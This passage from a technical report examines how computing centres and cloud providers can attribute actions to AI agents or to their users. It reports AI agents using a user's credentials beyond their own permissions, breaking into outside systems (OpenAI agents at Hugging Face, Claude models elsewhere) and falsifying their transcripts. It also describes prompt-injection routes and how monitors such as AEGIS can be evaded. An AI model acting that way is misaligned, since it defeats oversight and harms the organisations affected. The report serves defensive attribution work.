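| Function or job that the agent started | The function's or job's role | None by default |
| The agent's own role | The agent's role | The role's name |

With a separate role, as with a separate Unix account, the principal field no longer names Maria. AWS partly fixes this with source identity, a value such as `maria` that a program can declare when it takes on a role. AWS says that nobody can change the value afterwards and that it persists if the session takes on another role. CloudTrail then records both the agent's role and Maria's name. A rule on the role can refuse any session that doesn't declare an approved name. The source identity wouldn't carry over to a Lambda function, though, because Lambda starts a new session for the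 function's own role.

Agents hosted on AWS's Bedrock AgentCore can get a token that identifies both the agent and the user. The agent presents the user's token, and AgentCore checks it and returns a token for the agent that includes the user's details. AWS also describes a custom version that puts the agent in `sub` and the user in a claim called `onBehalfOf`. Like Red Hat's example token, this reverses the standard order, so a service could mistake the agent for the user.

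### Agent identities at Microsoft and Google

Microsoft and Google have both built identities specifically for agents. Their designs in the previews of late 2025 differed most in how they dealt with the responsible person:

| | Microsoft Entra Agent ID | Google Cloud agent identity |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent gets | An entry in the organisation's directory, made from a shared blueprint | A SPIFFE-based name and certificate for one deployed agent |
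| Where the responsible person appears | A sponsor, listed on the directory entry | Not in the name, which contains the organisation, project and agent |
| What the log shows | Sign-ins that administrators can filter for agents | The agent's name as the principal in audit entries |

In Entra, Microsoft's system for managing logins, an agent identity has no password or key of its own. The service that runs the agents authenticates with the blueprint's credentials and requests a token for a particular agent. If the agent acts for a user, the token has the user as its subject and the agent as the client. Microsoft distinguishes an agent's sponsor, who is accountable for its purpose and whether it should still exist, from an owner, who manages its technical settings.

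The sponsor need not be the person who gave the agent its task. Maria's supervisor might sponsor an agent that five students use. Staff could then learn from the sponsor field whom to call, but not who requested the job. A sign-in entry records that an agent obtained a token but not what the agent did with it. To attribute a job, staff would have to match the token to the log of the service that ran it.

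Google creates an agent's identity when someone deploys the agent on the company's hosting platform, and the identity lasts until they delete the agent. Agents don't share an identity by default, which avoids the problem of four copies of a trading agent having the same name. The name doesn't include a person, so a centre would have to keep its own record of who is responsible for each agent, or infer this from the project.

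Google's audit logs can already record two identities when someone uses an ordinary service account. If Maria's login impersonates a service account, the audit entry can list the service account as the principal and Maria in a separate field for the delegation. The program's name appears in another field, `callerSuppliedUserAgent`, which is labeled to show that the name comes from the caller.

Both products were designed mainly for agents that run on a company's platform. If Maria starts Claude Code on her laptop and it runs Microsoft's `az` command or Google's `gcloud`, the command will normally use her existing login. The log will then show her name and no agent identity, as on AWS.

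### How many organisations can tell the difference?

In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit industry association, 68% of organisations said they can't clearly distinguish AI agents' activity from people's, according to the CSA's March 2026 press release, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human*.

The full report, *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), states that 32% of respondents could "very clearly" distinguish agents from humans. The headline omits "very", but its 68% is everyone else, including people who thought they could tell the two apart fairly well.

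Other answers in the survey are more optimistic:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Can trace an agent's actions to their context or initiator (somewhat or strongly agree) | 69% |
| Policies explicitly differentiate agents from people (somewhat or strongly agree) | 64% |
| Agents use an application or workload identity | 52% |
| Agents use a shared or generic service account | 43% |
| Agents have their own dedicated identity | 36% |
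| Agents operate under a person's identity | 31% |

The shares for the identity arrangements add up to more than 100% because respondents could choose several. They are shares of organisations, not agents, so an organisation with one agent under a dedicated identity and a thousand under employees' logins could appear in both rows.

The 69% and the 68% can both be right, because a company may know who started an agent without being able to pick out its actions in a log. A computing centre that sees `maria` beside every job is in the same position. But some respondents may also have answered generously, since only 25% strongly agreed that they could trace an agent's actions, and 44% agreed somewhat.

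CSA's online survey in January 2026 received 228 responses from IT and security professionals. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about six percentage points for the main result, but CSA doesn't describe its sample as random, so the real uncertainty could be larger. Some answers also seem inconsistent. In one question, 18% said their organisation used no AI agents at all, while in another only 15% said it used none in production.

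Aembit commissioned and paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire, and CSA's analysts interpreted the results. Aembit sells identity and access management for AI agents, so it benefits if companies believe they have this problem. This is a reason to rely on the survey's exact wording rather than the headline, though it doesn't make the answers false.

Even a perfectly representative survey of this kind would measure confidence, not accuracy. Someone who answers "very clearly" may be relying on a user-agent string or an MCP mark and may never have noticed the agents that use the command line, while someone less confident may know the gaps in their logs better. To measure accuracy, researchers would have to show staff log entries whose source the researchers already knew and count the mistakes.

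## Does a separate identity help if the agent can still use its user's login?

Suppose the centre gives Maria's agent its own account, `maria-agent`, but leaves her SSH key where the agent can read it. A job under `maria-agent` very probably came from the agent, since Maria has little reason to use that account except for repairs. But a job under `maria` could have come from either of them. A person's credential is evidence that the person acted only if no agent can use it.

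The size of this problem depends on how many agents the cluster has. Let *p* be the share of all jobs that agents submit, and *c* the share of agents' jobs that carry the agent's own credential. If people always submit under their own names, the share of jobs under people's names that really come from agents is:

*p*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *pc*)

If agents submit 55.8% of jobs (the doubtful Harvard figure) and use their own credentials for nine in ten of them, about 11% of the jobs under people's names are agents' jobs. If they use their own credentials for only half, the share is 39%. At a centre where agents submit 5% of jobs and use their own credentials for nine in ten, the share is only 0.5%. The fraction of agents' jobs submitted with their own credentials, *c*, is hard to measure because the jobs that lower it look like people's jobs.

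### Which credential will the agent use?

Some agents use the credential they are given. A separate identity works well for them, and any mistakes are accidents, such as a configuration file that still points to Maria's key. A comment on each job would work nearly as well, though only the account carries over to `final.sh`.

Other agents, and their users, use whichever credential works. Suppose `tune.sh` fails under `maria-agent` because that account can't read a dataset in Maria's home directory. The agent tries again with her SSH key, and the job runs. It hasn't tried to hide anything, and its transcript would show the switch. Maria might also make the switch herself by restarting the harness from her own shell after the third permission error. Centres will probably see this case most often. Tighter limits on agents' accounts can therefore make the records less accurate, because each refused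 request is a reason to use the user's login instead.

An agent could also be misaligned, meaning it pursues a goal that neither Maria nor its developer intended, or hostile text could have redirected it. Such an agent might choose Maria's login because her name attracts less attention.

| Agent | Maria's login within reach | Maria's login out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the credential it gets | Agent's name, apart from accidents | Agent's name |
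| Takes whichever credential works | Sometimes Maria's name | Agent's name, with more failed jobs |
| Misaligned or redirected | Whichever name suits the agent or the attacker | Agent's name, on a job Maria may not have wanted |

### What processes under one user ID share

Linux decides whether a process may read a file mainly from the process's user ID (UID) and groups. The permissions on Maria's private SSH key let only UID 20417 read it. Her colleagues can't read the key, but her harness can, because it runs as 20417. In *CapSeal*, which presents a design for keeping secrets away from agents, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) write that agents typically get secrets through environment variables, local files or forwarding sockets (which let a process use a key that another program holds).

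A passphrase on the key doesn't help much. Maria usually types it once, and a helper program called `ssh-agent` (not an AI agent) then signs login requests for her. The helper will normally sign for any process that has her UID and can reach its socket, so an AI agent can log in with her key without reading it.

Credentials also end up in places their owners forget. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for AI agents in healthcare, reports an audit that found credentials in shell start-up files, in project folders and in configuration files that any user of the machine could read.

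On a Slurm cluster, an agent in Maria's session doesn't need any of these secrets, because MUNGE checks only the agent's UID. Even if the centre removed every key from her home directory, the agent could still submit jobs as her. To prevent this, the centre has to run the agent under another UID or cut it off from MUNGE.

### A separate account or container

A separate Unix account keeps the agent away from Maria's private files and her MUNGE credentials, but she will still run code that the agent wrote. If she submits the agent's `tune.sh` herself, the script runs on gpu07 under her UID, 20417, and its last line submits `final.sh` in her name, even though the agent never left its own account. A centre can stop the agent from editing Maria's start-up files, but stopping her from running the agent's programs would defeat most of the purpose of having an agent.

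A separate account on the cluster also doesn't stop an agent on Maria's laptop from using her cluster access. If the harness runs under her laptop login, it can use the SSH connection she has opened, as in ASCEND. To prevent this, she would need to run the agent under a separate account or in a virtual machine on the laptop, which the centre probably doesn't manage.

The protection a container gives depends on what the agent inside it can reach. Apptainer normally keeps Maria's UID and makes her home directory visible inside the container, so the agent still has the same keys. If the centre hid both the home directory and the MUNGE socket, the agent could submit jobs only through a program outside the container.

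### Brokers that hold the secrets

A broker is a program that holds credentials and uses them for an agent without handing them over. *Caging the Agents* puts one in a second container next to the agent's. The agent sends a request without a key to a local address, and the broker adds the key, forwards the request and returns the answer. The broker also limits the number, size and destinations of the agent's requests. An attacker who took over the agent could still misuse the broker within those limits, but couldn't copy the key and use it elsewhere.

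Jin and colleagues extend the idea to SSH. Their broker carries out the SSH action itself, and the agent holds only a non-transferable permission for a narrow set of actions. The broker also keeps an audit trail designed to reveal tampering. They have built a prototype and plan to test it against hostile instructions and misuse of SSH.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports a test of a commercial product, Corvic Security Vault. The agent's code named a connection and completed an authenticated call without holding a reusable credential. Unrelated destinations received no credential. The researchers tested only this product, in their own account and with read-only requests, so the result shows that separating the agent from the credential can work but doesn't measure how often it fails. They also leave open which actions an agent should be allowed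 to take and when a person should approve them.

A broker helps with attribution because it can record everything the agent does through it in one log. But the broker has to run under a different UID from the agent, or the agent may be able to read its secrets. It also needs a way to identify each caller. If Maria and her agent both connect as UID 20417, the broker's log is as ambiguous as Slurm's.

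If the broker submits `tune.sh` with Maria's key, Slurm runs the job as Maria, and the script can then submit `final.sh` in her name without going through the broker, just as it could bypass a gateway. A broker for Slurm should therefore submit the agent's jobs as `maria-agent`.

Brokers are not yet standard practice. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that agent software still handles secrets ad hoc, and that sharing them among agents makes actions harder to trace. Another survey, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), recommends credentials that last for only one task. These give an attacker less time to use a stolen credential, but people and programs have to authenticate more often.

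### What a touch or a fresh login proves

A centre could ask Maria for something the agent can't supply, such as a touch on a hardware security key, instead of restricting the agent. This small device holds a private key and normally signs a request only after somebody touches it. Software on her computer can't copy the private key or touch the device. OpenSSH, the most common SSH software, supports these devices and by default requires a touch for each login.

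A touch shows that somebody was at the device when a request was waiting, but not who it was, unless the device also checks a PIN or fingerprint. The standards for these keys distinguish "user presence" from "user verification". Most of the devices have no screen, so even a verified user relies on the computer to display what she is approving.

A fresh login with only a password is weak evidence that a person is present, because any program that has the password can enter it. Confirmation on a phone is better evidence, provided the agent can't control the phone.

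Both methods also prove only that a person was present at one moment. With ASCEND, for example, any command in the eight hours after a login could be Maria's or the agent's. To show that a person was present for a particular job, the centre would need a touch of the security key at submission. Neither `sbatch` nor MUNGE requires one. A site could write a tool that has the key sign a hash of the script and its options, and a job-submit plugin that checks the signature and records the result in AdminComment.

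Requiring a touch for every job would be impractical. The busiest user at IN2P3 submitted about 34,000 jobs a day on average in 2024, and timers, workflow managers and `tune.sh` submit jobs when nobody is there. A centre could instead mark the jobs that a person confirmed and treat the rest as "unknown". Under Maria's name, the unknown jobs would include both her own automated work and anything an agent submitted with her login. The centre could require confirmation only for very large jobs, where a few seconds of a person's time would matter little.

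Even then, a touch shows that Maria was present, not that she chose what was run. She may touch her key without reading the agent's script, and NERSC's warning about approval fatigue applies to touches as it does to other approval prompts. The record would look the same if she had written the script and typed the command herself.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) is a design proposal for recording the agent's part and the person's part separately. The agent has its own hardware-protected key. A person signs a mandate that limits what the agent may do, and can also approve individual actions from another device. Each record names both the credential and the person who authorised its use. This would give better evidence than a touch alone. The agent also doesn't control the second device's screen, although it may have written the description that appears there.

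### The right name on an unwanted job

Even if the centre keeps the agent from reaching Maria's login and correctly records that `maria-agent` submitted a job while acting for her, she may not have wanted the job. Hostile text could have redirected the agent, making it what Li calls a "hijacked authorized agent".

The attacker doesn't need root access or a stolen credential. Li lists the places where hostile text could reach an agent: scientific files such as logs and READMEs, the scheduler's output, tools and their descriptions, shared storage, and messages from other agents. Text in shared storage can remain there until an agent reads it. The person who planted it may have logged out long before the job entered the queue, so an investigator wouldn't find them by checking who was logged in at the time.

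A separate account can keep the agent out of Maria's other projects. But the agent can still spend this project's budget on an unrelated job, and the job's record will have the right name, budget and directory.

Nobody can recognise such a job unless someone has written down what the task allows. Li acknowledges that this is hard for exploratory work. Maria may not know whether her request covers a different network, or a week on eight GPUs, until she sees the early results. Li plans a benchmark, TaskBound, that pairs each task with an explicit policy and measures whether hostile content redirects the agent, but he has not yet reported results.

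### Checking behaviour against the task

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li et al.) describes a system called AEGIS that checks an agent's behaviour while it runs. Each agent gets a profile of what its task permits, including the folders it may read, the programs it may start, the network addresses it may contact and the amount of data it may send. Users can write the profile themselves, start from a template or have a language model derive it from the task description. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the agent's Slurm job ID so that an attacker can't substitute a more permissive one.

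An eBPF program on each compute node then records the agent's file access, network connections and new processes. By default, it sends a signed summary once a second to a central verifier, which compares the summary with the profile. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the job down, remove its access to files, suspend it, or end it and revoke its credentials.

The researchers ran four kinds of attack on one 256-core machine, three times each. AEGIS detected all 12, typically about half a second after the attack began. The delay was mostly due to the test starting attacks halfway through the one-second reporting interval. In a separate simulation, AEGIS raised no alerts on 42 harmless actions from six workflows.

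These results are very weak evidence of how AEGIS would perform on a working cluster. The same researchers designed the attacks and the system, and repeating one attack three times doesn't show how well AEGIS handles a different one. In the simulation, AEGIS missed one of the four attacks when its optional check for known hostile text was off, which is the default.

The harmless actions are an even smaller sample. A system that wrongly flagged one action in 100 would have about a two-in-three chance of raising no alerts on 42 independent actions. At the median rate measured at Harvard, an agent would run 42 commands in about 12 minutes. If each command counted as one action, that error rate would produce a false alarm roughly every half hour for each agent, and some of those alarms could suspend a legitimate job.

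AEGIS also doesn't solve the problem of Maria's login. It checks only agents that already have a profile, so the centre has to know beforehand which jobs are agents' jobs. An agent on the login node has no job ID to tie a profile to. When `tune.sh` submits `final.sh`, the new job has a new ID and needs a new profile. If the agent submits it as an ordinary job of Maria's, the design has no way to give it one.

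The researchers acknowledge that AEGIS is only as good as its profiles. An unwanted training run that uses the permitted folders and programs would not violate its profile. AEGIS could supplement Slurm's records with a written statement of the task's limits, which an investigator could compare with what the job did.

### Tracing agents after the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. The investigations into the break-in are useful evidence on attribution because OpenAI ran the agents itself and had their transcripts, which few computing centres would have.

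According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but didn't know who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data. On 19 July, an alert that seemed unrelated led OpenAI to investigate its agents. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also seen the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account that OpenAI was investigating. The attack had lasted from 11 to 13 July, so the companies connected it to OpenAI a week after it ended.

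That established whose agents they were, but not which agent had done what. Earlier in the summer, many of OpenAI's research workloads had used the same credential for an internal software server, so a request under that credential could have come from any of them. OpenAI stopped giving it to new workloads in early July, before the break-in.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports an attempt to trace messages between agents back to their senders. Two people from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took a random sample of 100 messages and traced 93 to a particular agent and the exact action that sent the message. They traced six more to an agent but not to an action.

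They got this result only after OpenAI gave them more transcripts, increasing the total from roughly 285 to about 1,300. The transcripts they had during the first two visits contained only about 30% of the relevant activity, because OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the break-in. A centre that kept only the transcripts it already found suspicious could also miss relevant activity.

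The transcripts also had no times for individual actions. METR estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the time, and checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. An investigator on a Slurm cluster would find this easier, because the job number in a transcript is enough to look up the accounting record.

Other gaps were harder to fill. Some transcripts ended early, and others lost activity when the agent's container restarted. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. METR saw only small, obvious cases, but concedes that successful enough tampering might leave no sign in the transcript. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in, did most of the analysis because there was far too much text for three people to read. METR spot-checked the model's work but couldn't rule out that it had misled the investigators.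 The investigation used about $400,000 in computing credits.

A similar review at Anthropic was much faster. It began on 23 July and by the next day had identified three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. Anthropic notified those organisations on 27 July. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six affected ones. The transcripts were enough to find the incidents quickly, but according to the law firm, Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure.

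Both companies were examining test environments where only agents issued commands, so their investigators had to work out which agent had acted, but not whether an agent or a person had. The 93 messages METR traced therefore don't show that anyone could separate Maria's commands from her agent's. Investigators outside the companies also have less evidence. In a letter, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress objects that nobody outside Anthropic can evaluate one of its claims about the incidents while it withholds the logs. A computing centre would have much the same difficulty if the only transcript of Maria's session were on her laptop.
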